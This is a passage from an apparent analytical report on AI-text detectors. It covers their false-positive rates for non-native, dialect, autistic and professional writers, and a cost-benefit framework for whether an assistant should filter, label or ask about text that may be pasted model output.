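In 2023, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, announced that its own research on the detector showed "no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners". Turnitin's detector was not among the seven that Liang and colleagues tested. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) reports Turnitin's objections that their study relied on only 91 essays and that these were under 150 words long. Ardito knew of no other research on the question and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that detectors were biased, although he thought it wouldn't be surprising if they were.

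Turnitin's claim applies only to longer texts. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin did find a significant difference between native and non-native writers in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. Most messages to an assistant are shorter than that, so for this use Turnitin's research is as much evidence for the concern as against it.

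ETS, the organisation that runs the GRE, built its own detectors for GRE essays. Jiang, a research scientist there, reports that they recognised ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. In a 2024 paper, Jiang and three colleagues compared the detectors' performance on native and non-native speakers and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

ETS had advantages that the developer of an assistant lacks. Hao, one of Jiang's co-authors, explains that standardised exams have fixed questions, fixed time limits and supervised candidates. ETS therefore has many essays that people certainly wrote, on the same questions as the essays the detector will check. It can measure the error rate for each group of candidates and correct a problem before using the detector. Hao considers accurate detection in open settings an unsolved problem.

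Studies of general-purpose detectors are less reassuring. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues' comparison of sixteen detectors, in which essays by learners of English were more often labelled machine-written. In *BAID* (2025), Basu, Zhang and Raheja tested four freely available detectors on thousands of American school essays. All three researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which sells its own detector.

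*BAID* doesn't define its measures clearly, which makes its results hard to interpret. It reports "recall" and says that low recall means wrongly flagging people, so recall seems to be the share of human texts that a detector correctly identifies as human. The false-positive rates in the table assume that reading.

| Detector | English learners' essays flagged | Other students' essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
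| Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| E5-small | 80% | 76% |
| ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

All four detectors flagged learners' essays more often, but only by 2 to 8 percentage points, a far smaller gap than in 2023. Two of the detectors flagged most essays by both groups, so their main fault is wrongly flagging people's writing in general rather than bias against learners.

### Czech learners were harder to predict

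*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech. It compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 of similar length by native speakers at primary and secondary school. It also compared 29 essays by proficient non-native speakers with 29 by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

For each essay, they calculated the average negative log-probability per token under a small Llama model, leaving out the first 50 tokens because the model has too little context there. They call this entropy, but it is the logarithm of perplexity, so a higher number means less predictable text. They did the same for Liang and colleagues' English essays.

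| Essays | Number | Average log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, non-native | 450 | 3.48 |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 |
| Czech, proficient non-native | 29 | 2.97 |
| Czech, native, aged 16–18 | 29 | 2.85 |
| English, TOEFL | 91 | 2.50 |
| English, US eighth grade | 88 | 2.99 |

The non-native Czech essays were less predictable than the native ones, the opposite of the English result, though both groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. The newer scoring model reproduced the English result, so the model can't be the reason for the reversal.

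Al Ali and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that language learners' limited vocabulary makes their text more predictable, while their spelling and grammar mistakes make it less predictable. Czech words change their endings much more than English words do, so learners have more chances to make mistakes. The explanation also fits the lower figure for proficient learners, who make fewer mistakes.

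The researchers then tested three detectors: a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a Czech version of RoBERTa that they trained, and a commercial product called Plagramme. Plagramme's makers gave them access to a non-public version. The table shows the share of human essays that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Non-native | Native schoolchildren | Proficient non-native | Native, aged 16–18 |
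|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Czech RoBERTa | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 3.5% |

None of the detectors was consistently worse for non-native writers. But Plagramme was tested on only 100 essays from each of the larger groups, which is too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

An earlier version of the RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of the non-native essays and 28% of the native schoolchildren's, but this apparent bias came from a formatting accident. The schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces, and the detector treated them as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays, a higher share than of the non-native ones. A similar accident could affect any comparison between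 two collections of essays.

Even the commercial detector, Plagramme, wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%), which were written by non-native English speakers, and none of the 88 American ones. Al Ali and colleagues present this as progress, since the best detector in 2023 flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, but the gap between the two groups is still large. The TOEFL essays have also been public since 2023, so the vendor could have used them to improve its product. Plagramme might flag a larger share of new essays by similar writers.

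Plagramme's scores on the English essays barely correlated with log-perplexity, so they must have depended on something other than predictability. Memorised exam phrases are one possibility, but Al Ali and colleagues did not look for the cause.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

When a detector scores two groups of writers differently, the cause could be their command of the language or their subjects, ages or file formats. *Style as a Confound* avoids this problem by comparing texts by non-native speakers with the versions that native-speaking editors returned. The author, topic and argument stay the same within each pair, so any change in a detector's score must come from the edits. The 135,389 pairs come from Wordvice, a professional English editing service where Gahye Jeong, one of the three researchers, works.

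The researchers ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. The table shows the results for the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as written without modern AI tools.

| Detector | Original versions flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
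| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The false-positive rates on the original versions therefore range from about 0 to 100%. (Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for some detectors, including 88.3% for RADAR.)

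The extreme figures say little about non-native writing, because they depend on how the researchers set the thresholds. Many of these detectors don't produce a probability. The researchers converted each raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 with a fixed formula, then flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, where ℓ is the mean log-likelihood per token, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ℓ + 5)))

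The score is above 0.5 whenever the average log-likelihood ℓ is above −5, which corresponds to a perplexity below about 148. The 200-token human passages in Janga and Zhan's test averaged −3.46, so a threshold of −5 would flag most human prose of ordinary length, whoever wrote it.

The near-zero rate for Binoculars may be just as misleading. Binoculars normally flags a text when its ratio is below 0.901, but the conversion formula in *Style as a Confound* gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, and the score passes 0.5 only when the ratio is above 1. If the paper uses the ratio in its usual form, the formula is reversed. The average converted score of 0.384 would then correspond to a ratio of about 0.905, very close to the normal threshold, so standard Binoculars might have flagged a large share of these documents.

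RoBERTa, RADAR and MAGE do produce probabilities, so 0.5 is a natural default for them. Their high false-positive rates are better evidence that someone who downloads a free detector and leaves its settings alone will wrongly flag many academic writers. A developer could reduce these rates by using similar human text to set the threshold. But the study has no comparable documents by native speakers, so it can't show whether the detectors would flag those less often.

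Comparing the two versions is more informative, because both went through the same formula. Editing by a native speaker lowered the scores from MAGE, RADAR and BiScope, as expected if non-native style makes human text look machine-written. But it raised the scores from Fast-DetectGPT, LastDE+ and all four detectors based on simple token statistics. After editing, the share of documents flagged fell by 13 percentage points for MAGE and rose by about 7 points for LastDE+.

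The Czech study suggests that the increases may occur because correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable, which can raise its AI score on detectors that rely on word probabilities. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was mainly asked to enrich the vocabulary, which made the text less predictable. Both changes bring a text closer to native English, but they can move a detector's score in opposite directions.

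The size of the change also depended on how heavily the documents were edited. When the researchers divided them into five groups by amount of editing, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least edited group and by 0.21 in the most edited. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes. The editors could use AI tools to find mechanical errors such as missing punctuation, but not to rewrite sentences.

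Having a text proofread can change whether a detector flags it, even if no model rewrites anything. Proofreading makes a false flag less likely with some detectors and more likely with others.

### Professional prose and other languages

The kind of text can matter more than the writer's first language. Al Ali and colleagues also ran their detectors on abstracts of theses published at Charles University in Prague in 2020 and 2021. The word-frequency classifier wrongly flagged 80% of the abstracts, compared with 9% of the non-native essays. The RoBERTa detector flagged 35% of the abstracts and Plagramme flagged 4%.

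Thesis abstracts use standard phrases and follow a standard order, and were among the most predictable human texts in the study. But within each collection, the detectors' scores correlated only weakly with predictability. The researchers had trained their two detectors on newspapers, magazines and books, which are unlike thesis abstracts, and this difference may have mattered more than predictability.

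*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites similar problems with medical writing. Rashidi and colleagues found in 2023 that detection software wrongly flagged up to about 8% of human-written manuscripts for some types of journal. Newer commercial detectors do better on scientific prose, as Pangram's and GPTZero's clean results in Epoch AI's test showed. There is much less evidence about cover letters, contracts, complaint letters and other routine documents that people paste into assistants. Their writers often reuse standard wording on purpose, so these documents may also be wrongly flagged.

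For most languages, developers have few detectors to choose from. Al Ali and colleagues could not find a working commercial detector made specifically for Czech and had to use a multilingual one. False-positive rates reported for other languages range from 8% for Originality.ai on unedited Arabic articles to 28.5% for a Pangram model on bilingual web pages. These tests also differ in text length, genre and threshold, so they can't be used to rank languages by error rate. Even so, they show that a developer can't assume a detector's English false-positive rate will hold in other languages.

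### Dialect, slang and disability

*BAID* also covers dialects and informal English. One part consists of short posts and messages in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English and Standard American English. Another pairs informal "GenZ" sentences with versions in standard English.

The unclear definition of recall matters more here. If it means the share of human texts correctly passed, Desklib flagged 88% of the human GenZ sentences and 59% of the standard ones. If it means the share of machine texts caught, the false-positive rate has to come from the reported precision:

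FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This formula assumes equal numbers of human and machine texts, which is how the researchers built the collection. Desklib's recall on the GenZ sentences was 0.12 and its precision was 0.16, which gives a false-positive rate of 63%, compared with 38% for standard English. On either reading, Desklib flagged the slang much more often.

The results for texts in African American English are similar. Desklib flagged 80% of them and 65% of those in Standard American English on one reading, or 33% and 12% on the other. RADAR's figures for the same texts can't be right on either reading, because they imply that it gave one label to more texts than the collection contains. The problem Basu and colleagues report with short informal writing is plausible, but their exact rates aren't reliable.

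Assuming again that recall refers to human texts, Desklib flagged 13% of the essays by Black students and 14% of those by white students. Yet in a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, about twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The survey doesn't show that detectors caused this difference, because accusations also depend on whose work teachers check and whose explanations they believe. The difference still gives developers a reason to monitor how people use flags as well as how often the detector raises them.

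Autistic students and academics have reported similar accusations, and some suspect their formal or repetitive style is the reason. Chambers and Kelley tested this with 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. They ran the posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism-forum posts were shorter on average, and the detector was more likely to flag shorter posts. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts, all cut to 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the autism-forum posts and 1.2% of the others, a difference of about five posts in a thousand.

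Predictability doesn't seem to explain this difference either, because the posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher. Differences in topic between the forums might explain some of it. The groups are imprecise, since anyone can post in either kind of forum and many autistic people don't have a diagnosis. Such mixing would normally make a difference look smaller, so the true one could be larger. Some posts date from as late as 2024, and a few may contain machine text. The detector is long out of date, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on a current commercial product.

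The low rates in this test are hard to reconcile with *Style as a Confound*, where the RoBERTa detector, also from OpenAI's 2019 release, flagged about 93% of human documents. Academic prose may resemble GPT-2's output much more than Reddit posts do, but a difference this large could also mean that one of the studies misread the detector's output. Until someone runs both collections through the same set-up, neither rate can be relied on to predict how this detector will treat new human writing.

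### Short messages in a second language

Of the kinds of text an assistant receives, there is the least evidence on short chat messages by people writing in a second language. The TOEFL essays were probably longer than most such messages. The Czech essays averaged over 300 words, and the median document in *Style as a Confound* had 950. *BAID* includes single sentences but doesn't sort them by the writer's first language. None of these collections contains questions or instructions typed to a chatbot.

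The direction of the error is unclear. People rarely proofread chat messages, so a learner's message may contain mistakes that make it look human to a detector based on word probabilities. Its simple vocabulary would make it look machine-written. If autocorrect fixes the spelling, the mistakes disappear but the simple vocabulary remains, which might be the worst combination for the user. In a 20-word message, a single misspelling could change the verdict. These predictions don't apply to trained detectors, whose errors depend on the examples they learned from.

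A developer could find out by asking learners at several levels to write messages under supervision, then comparing their false-positive rate with that of native speakers doing the same tasks. The test would have to be large, because the rates are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

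messages. If the rates are 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. If they are 0.1% and 0.2%, it is about 23,500, and the developer would need that many for each language or level of proficiency that it wanted to check separately.

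## When does a filter do more good than harm?

Even a detector with low error rates can do more harm than good if machine text is rare or wrong flags have serious consequences. Whether a developer should use one depends on how often its flags are right and what the assistant does with a flagged passage.

### One million passages

Suppose an assistant receives one million passages and models wrote 5% of them, or 50,000. If the detector's false-positive rate is 5%, it wrongly flags 47,500 of the 950,000 human passages, whatever their length. The number of machine passages it correctly flags does depend on length. The table uses the shares of machine text that Binoculars caught in Janga and Zhan's test.

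| Passage length | Machine text caught | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10.5% | 5,250 | 47,500 | 10.0% |
| 50 tokens | 21.6% | 10,800 | 47,500 | 18.5% |
| 200 tokens | 59.1% | 29,550 | 47,500 | 38.4% |

At 10 tokens, the detector's precision is 10%, only double the 5% that random flagging would achieve. Even at 200 tokens, most of its flags are wrong.

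Reducing false flags would help more than catching more machine text. A detector that caught every machine passage but kept the same 5% false-positive rate would have a precision of 51%. One that still caught only 59.1% of machine passages but wrongly flagged 0.5% of human passages would have a precision of 86%.

The base rate probably also varies with length, because pasted answers tend to be long and typed questions short. For 10-token messages it may be well below 5%, which would make precision even lower than the table shows.

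### Twenty messages from one person

People send many messages, so their chance of a false flag adds up. If a user writes 20 messages without help, the false-positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

After 100 messages it is 63%.

In practice, a detector's errors on one person's messages aren't independent, because the messages share a writing style, a language and often a subject. In the web study by Visokay and colleagues, false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. The same could happen to a user who begins every message with the same saved instructions. The amount of clustering varies, though. In the admissions essays, the false "Mixed" verdicts were mostly scattered across applicants.

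When false flags cluster, fewer people receive them, but those people receive more of them. In the earlier example, the detector's false-positive rate is 1% overall, but 8.2% for the tenth of users who write in a second language and 0.2% for everyone else. After 20 messages, 82% of the second-language writers and 4% of the others, or 12% of all users, have had at least one false flag.

A second flag adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first, so a developer who acts only after two flags may still fail to protect some users. If everyone had the same 1% false-positive rate and errors were independent, only 1.7% of users would get at least two false flags in 20 messages. In the example with two groups, half of the second-language writers would, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the others.

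A second detector of a different kind is a better check. Visokay and colleagues ran a freely available Pangram model and Binoculars on 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that were wholly or partly in English. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring both to agree would therefore cut the false-positive rate to 0.3%, from about 3% for Binoculars alone and 10% for the Pangram model alone.

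Requiring both detectors to flag a passage misses more machine text. On the RAID collection, each detector caught about 72% of the machine text, but both caught only 58%. The loss could be much larger on newer text, because Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that the Pangram model flagged.

### Weighing right flags against wrong ones

Let p be the base rate, B the benefit of a right flag and C the cost of a wrong one. The average passage then brings a benefit of p × TPR × B and a cost of (1 − p) × FPR × C. A developer should flag passages only if the benefit is larger, which means

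TPR / FPR > ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

Whether a filter does more good than harm depends on how many times more likely the detector is to flag a machine passage than a human one. The ratio needed is higher when machine text is rarer or wrong flags do more harm. If 5% of passages are machine-written, and a wrong flag does as much harm as a right flag does good, the ratio must be more than 19, because there are 19 human passages for every machine one.

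The same rule can be written in terms of precision:

precision > C / (B + C)

If a wrong flag does nine times as much harm as a right flag does good, precision has to be above 90%. B and C can be measured in any unit, such as minutes of the user's time, as long as both use the same one. This threshold doesn't include the resources needed to run the detector.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* proposes a policy cap, which is easier to set because it requires no estimate of how much harm errors do, but it ignores the base rate. With false positives capped at 0.5%, a detector that catches 98% of machine text has a precision of 91% if a model wrote 5% of the passages, but only 16% if a model wrote 0.1% of them. A developer could use a cap to limit the harm to users and the decision rule to check whether the filter is worth having.

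### A short message and a long passage

On 50-token messages, a calibrated Binoculars detector catches 21.6% of machine-written messages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, a ratio of 4.3. If 5% of messages are machine-written, the filter does more good than harm only if a correct flag does at least 4.4 times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. If 1% are machine-written, a correct flag would have to do 23 times as much good. If the developer used the threshold for 200-token passages instead, the detector would wrongly flag 16.7% of human-written messages. The ratio would then be at most 6, even if the detector caught every machine-written message.

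The next table compares this result with those of commercial detectors. For the 500-word passages, it uses Epoch AI's imitations of an author's style, which were harder to detect than text from plain prompts. The last two columns give the greatest harm from a wrong flag that the rule allows, as a multiple of the benefit from a right one.

| Detector and passage | TPR | FPR | TPR / FPR | Highest cost, 5% base rate | Highest cost, 1% base rate |
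|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, 50 tokens | 21.6% | 5% | 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Pangram, complete texts under 50 words | 98.3% | 1.2% | 82 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Originality.ai, 500 words | 82% | 3.8% | 21 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Pangram, 500 words | 90% | at most 0.6% | at least 150 | at least 7.9 | at least 1.5 |

The second row is less useful than it looks, because Pangram has since raised its minimum length to 75 words.

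For the 500-word passage, Pangram meets the rule at a 5% base rate even if a wrong flag does nearly eight times as much harm as a right one does good. This figure uses the 0.6% bound, which assumes independent errors. If errors are fully clustered, the bound is 3% and the harm can be at most 1.6 times the good.

Larger tests suggest that Pangram's actual false-positive rate is much lower. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two, counting "Mixed" verdicts as flags. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.03%. At 0.03%, the acceptable harm would be almost 160 times the benefit.

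Developers should apply the rule separately to each kind of text. Originality.ai's ratio was about 10 on fiction and about 83 on blog posts and scientific writing, although the 83 is based on only three false flags. At a 5% base rate, a developer could reasonably act on some of this detector's flags on blog posts but ignore the same flags on short stories.

### What each action costs

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens to the passage next, and deleting it is the most harmful option. A user might paste in a cover letter she wrote herself and ask whether it is too long, and the assistant would receive only the question. She would probably notice and paste the letter again, and the detector would flag it again. If the filter removed only one paragraph, she might not notice. If the assistant can send email, a missing paragraph could be the one containing the instruction not to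 contact a client before Friday.

Rewriting the passage keeps most of its content but changes the wording, which may be what the user asked about. For example, an assistant can't proofread a sentence that a filter has already altered. Rewriting can also lose information. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, point out that systems that turn users' statements into stored notes often drop the cue that an activity is ongoing. Rewriting also does little about carried-over text, because a false claim or a bad plan usually survives a change of wording.

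Keeping the passage out of stored memory leaves the current answer unchanged. If the detector flags a passage wrongly, the user may have to repeat a preference in a later conversation. The harm is greater if the missing note was about an allergy, or if the user relies on the assistant to remember something and doesn't realise that it hasn't. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the user which notes the assistant didn't save.

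Asking the user takes a few seconds, and the user often knows the answer. "Is this from an earlier conversation?" is a better question than "Did an AI write this?" because it doesn't sound like an accusation and is closer to what the developer wants to know. But with a false-positive rate of 5%, 47,500 human-written passages in every million passages checked would trigger the question, and users would soon start dismissing it.

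The table applies the rule with invented costs, counting the benefit of a right flag as 1 for every action.

| Action | Assumed cost of a wrong flag | Precision needed | TPR / FPR needed at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user | 0.5 | 33% | 9.5 |
| Keeping the passage out of memory | 2 | 67% | 38 |
| Deleting the passage | 20 | 95% | 380 |

Given these harms, a Binoculars result on a 50-token message doesn't justify any of the three actions. Pangram's results on 500-word passages justify asking the user or keeping the passage out of memory. Epoch AI's sample is too small to show whether Pangram's results also justify deleting the passage.

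### Labelling what was pasted

A developer can also leave the passage in place and label it for the assistant. The label could mark the text as pasted, which the chat window can record directly, or as probably written by a model, which is only a detector's estimate.

Marking pasted text is useful whether a person or a model wrote it. Panthi and colleagues found that when a user asks for an edit, pastes in the text and then types a casual remark underneath, models often treat the remark as part of the text. In one case, the remark "I barely slept last night" appeared in the edited version of a technical question as "After a sleepless night, I can't decide whether this approach is justified".

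The researchers built 300 such examples and ran them on 20 models. When the remark was on the next line, the models included it in the edited text between 7.7% and 66.7% of the time. Adding an extra blank line didn't significantly reduce the problem in any model, but putting markers around the pasted text did in 19 of the 20. The table shows the three most advanced models.

| Model | Remark on the next line | Markers around the pasted text | Markers and an instruction to leave out other text |
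|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

At least one product already marks pasted text. In September 2026, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code began marking pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks in its chat box for the VS Code editor. That limit would leave a third of the 300 examples unmarked. The chat box also can't find the boundary between the user's own words and other text if the user writes the whole message elsewhere and pastes it in. Messages that arrive by dictation or from other software have no record of pasting.

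A paste mark isn't evidence that a model wrote the text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) looked for survey participants who had used a language model and found at least one copy or paste event in 30.7% of responses. The researchers considered a single event too weak a sign, so they looked for people who had both copied the survey's text and pasted text from outside it. Even that rule can flag someone who copied a word to look it up.

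A "probably machine-written" label is riskier. The model might give the user's own words less weight, or tell her that her letter reads like AI. Panthi and colleagues tested only boundary markers, so a developer would have to measure the effect of an authorship label before using one.

### When a correct flag needs no action

Much pasted model text is welcome, and the decision rule can allow for this. If acting on welcome machine text does as much harm as acting on human text, the share of flags that fall on unwelcome machine text has to exceed C / (B + C). If one in five machine-written passages is unwelcome to the user, only 20% of even a perfect detector's flags fall on unwelcome text. That isn't enough to justify asking the user, which requires 33% with the invented values above.

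A better detector can't solve this problem, because the missing information is about what the user wants. Other evidence might help, such as a passage matching a known "seed" prompt, or the user saying she opened a new conversation because the old one had gone wrong.

### Accusations and silent filters

Reported cases of harm from detectors mostly involve someone accusing a writer. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, told NPR that a prospective client emailed her to say several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and believes she lost the job of writing a full book proposal because of the results. The client confirmed that she had screened the sample but said she chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will help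 show that a person wrote the text.

Some of the best-known cases remain disputed, so they can't be counted as false flags. The New Indian Express reports that Hachette cancelled its contract for Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations of AI-assisted writing, in which Pangram's detector played a part. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after giving the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. According to Visokay and colleagues, the author denies using AI and the organisers had not reached a conclusion. These cases show that a flag can damage a writer's reputation before anyone knows whether it is correct.

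Low error rates can still produce many accusations. The New Indian Express cites an Australian government committee's warning that a false-positive rate of 0.7% could mean more than 60,000 flagged texts in a semester. That implies about 8.6 million student texts written without AI.

Letting machine text through also does harm. In February 2023, a flood of AI-written stories forced Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, to stop accepting submissions for a time. He told NPR that monthly submissions had by then doubled from about 1,100. Clarke doesn't use detectors on manuscripts but thinks some could help editors who check the results. He says editors should reject a suspicious submission without accusing the writer.

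An assistant's silent filter is closer to Clarke's rejection. No client or publisher learns of the flag, so a false flag is unlikely to lose the user a job. The usual harm is a worse answer or a forgotten preference, which is much less serious than a lost job but can happen many times.

Secrecy also removes the user's chance to object. McGraw received an email and could tell the client that the work was her own. A user whose paragraph silently disappears may only conclude that the assistant is unreliable. The developer then receives no complaints about the detector and has no easy way to discover that it makes more mistakes than expected.

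A filter's flags become more like accusations if people can see them. An employer or school that provides the assistant might be able to read its logs, and could then use a flag meant for the model as evidence against the person who typed the message. A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong flag by not storing flags under users' names.

### Estimating the base rate

The decision rule needs a base rate, and the share of passages that a detector flags isn't one, because it includes false flags and leaves out missed machine text. The flagged share is

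flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the base rate:

p = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the opening example, Binoculars flagged 58,300 of one million 50-token passages, or 5.83%. The formula gives (5.83 − 5) / (21.6 − 5) = 0.05, the 5% assumed at the start.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) uses it to compare review articles with other scientific papers. One of the study's two methods classified 13.1% of computer science reviews from 2020 to 2022 as machine-written, compared with 1.9% of other papers. Few if any of these could have been machine-written, so the researchers corrected each group using its own false-positive rate. Without the correction, reviews would have appeared to contain far more machine text than other papers, even if models were used equally in both.

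The same problem arises in Visokay and colleagues' study of web pages. Their free Pangram model had false-positive rates of 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones. Suppose it caught 72% of machine text, as it did in RAID, and flagged 30% of the pages in each group. The formula would then put the base rate at 38% for English-only pages and 3% for bilingual ones.

The researchers replaced the simple formula with a statistical model that combines both detectors and lets the false-positive rate vary with language, length, type of website and how well other sites link to it. They estimated false-positive rates from 30 collections of pages gathered before 2022, and true-positive rates from labelled test texts. For August 2026, the model gives a base rate of 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

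The choice of test texts strongly affects the result. The Pangram model had trained on texts from one of the labelled collections. Including that collection would have raised the model's measured true-positive rate from 73% to 90%, and Visokay and colleagues calculate that this would have made the estimated base rate about a fifth too low.

Error rates can also change over time as people and models write differently. The researchers let the rates shift once after 2021. Keeping the rates fixed raised the estimate to 27.7% but fit the data much worse. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate change continuously, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. A rising share of flagged text can mean more machine text or more false flags, and you can't tell which from the flags alone.

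### No measured rate for assistants

No published study seems to have measured how much of the text people send to assistants is written by models. The public chat logs don't record which text users pasted. Panthi and colleagues searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for messages that combine a request with text to edit, and found 20,348 likely examples. Two people checked 100 of them; one confirmed 94 and the other 93. The search shows that such messages occur in many kinds of task, but not how common they are or who wrote the text.

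The 24% for web pages is a poor substitute, because many messages to an assistant are much shorter than the pages it covers.

A developer could estimate the base rate from its own traffic, but the estimate would be unreliable for short messages. Suppose the true base rate for 50-token messages is 5% and the developer assumes Binoculars has a 5% false-positive rate. The developer would estimate a base rate of 2.1% if the false-positive rate is actually 4.5%, and 7.9% if it is actually 5.5%.

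Long passages allow a much better estimate of the base rate. If Pangram flags 4.6% of them, catches 90% of machine text and has a false-positive rate between zero and 0.6%, then between 4.5% and 5.1% of them are machine-written. This estimate applies only to long passages, and it depends on knowing the detector's error rates for the kinds of text that users paste.

The developer may not need a precise figure. The decision rule can be turned around to give the lowest base rate at which a filter is worthwhile:

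p > C / (C + B × TPR / FPR)

| Cost of a wrong flag compared with the benefit of a right one | Binoculars, 50 tokens | Pangram, 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19% | at most 0.7% |
| Ten times as large | 70% | at most 6% |

Binoculars would do more good than harm on 50-token messages only if a model had written at least a fifth of them. That is unlikely, so the developer can rule out Binoculars for these messages without measuring the base rate. For an action that does little harm when a flag is wrong, such as asking a question, Pangram does more good than harm on long passages at almost any plausible base rate, provided that enough of the flagged text is unwelcome. The exact base rate matters mainly when the developer is considering an action on long text that would do more harm if the flag were wrong.
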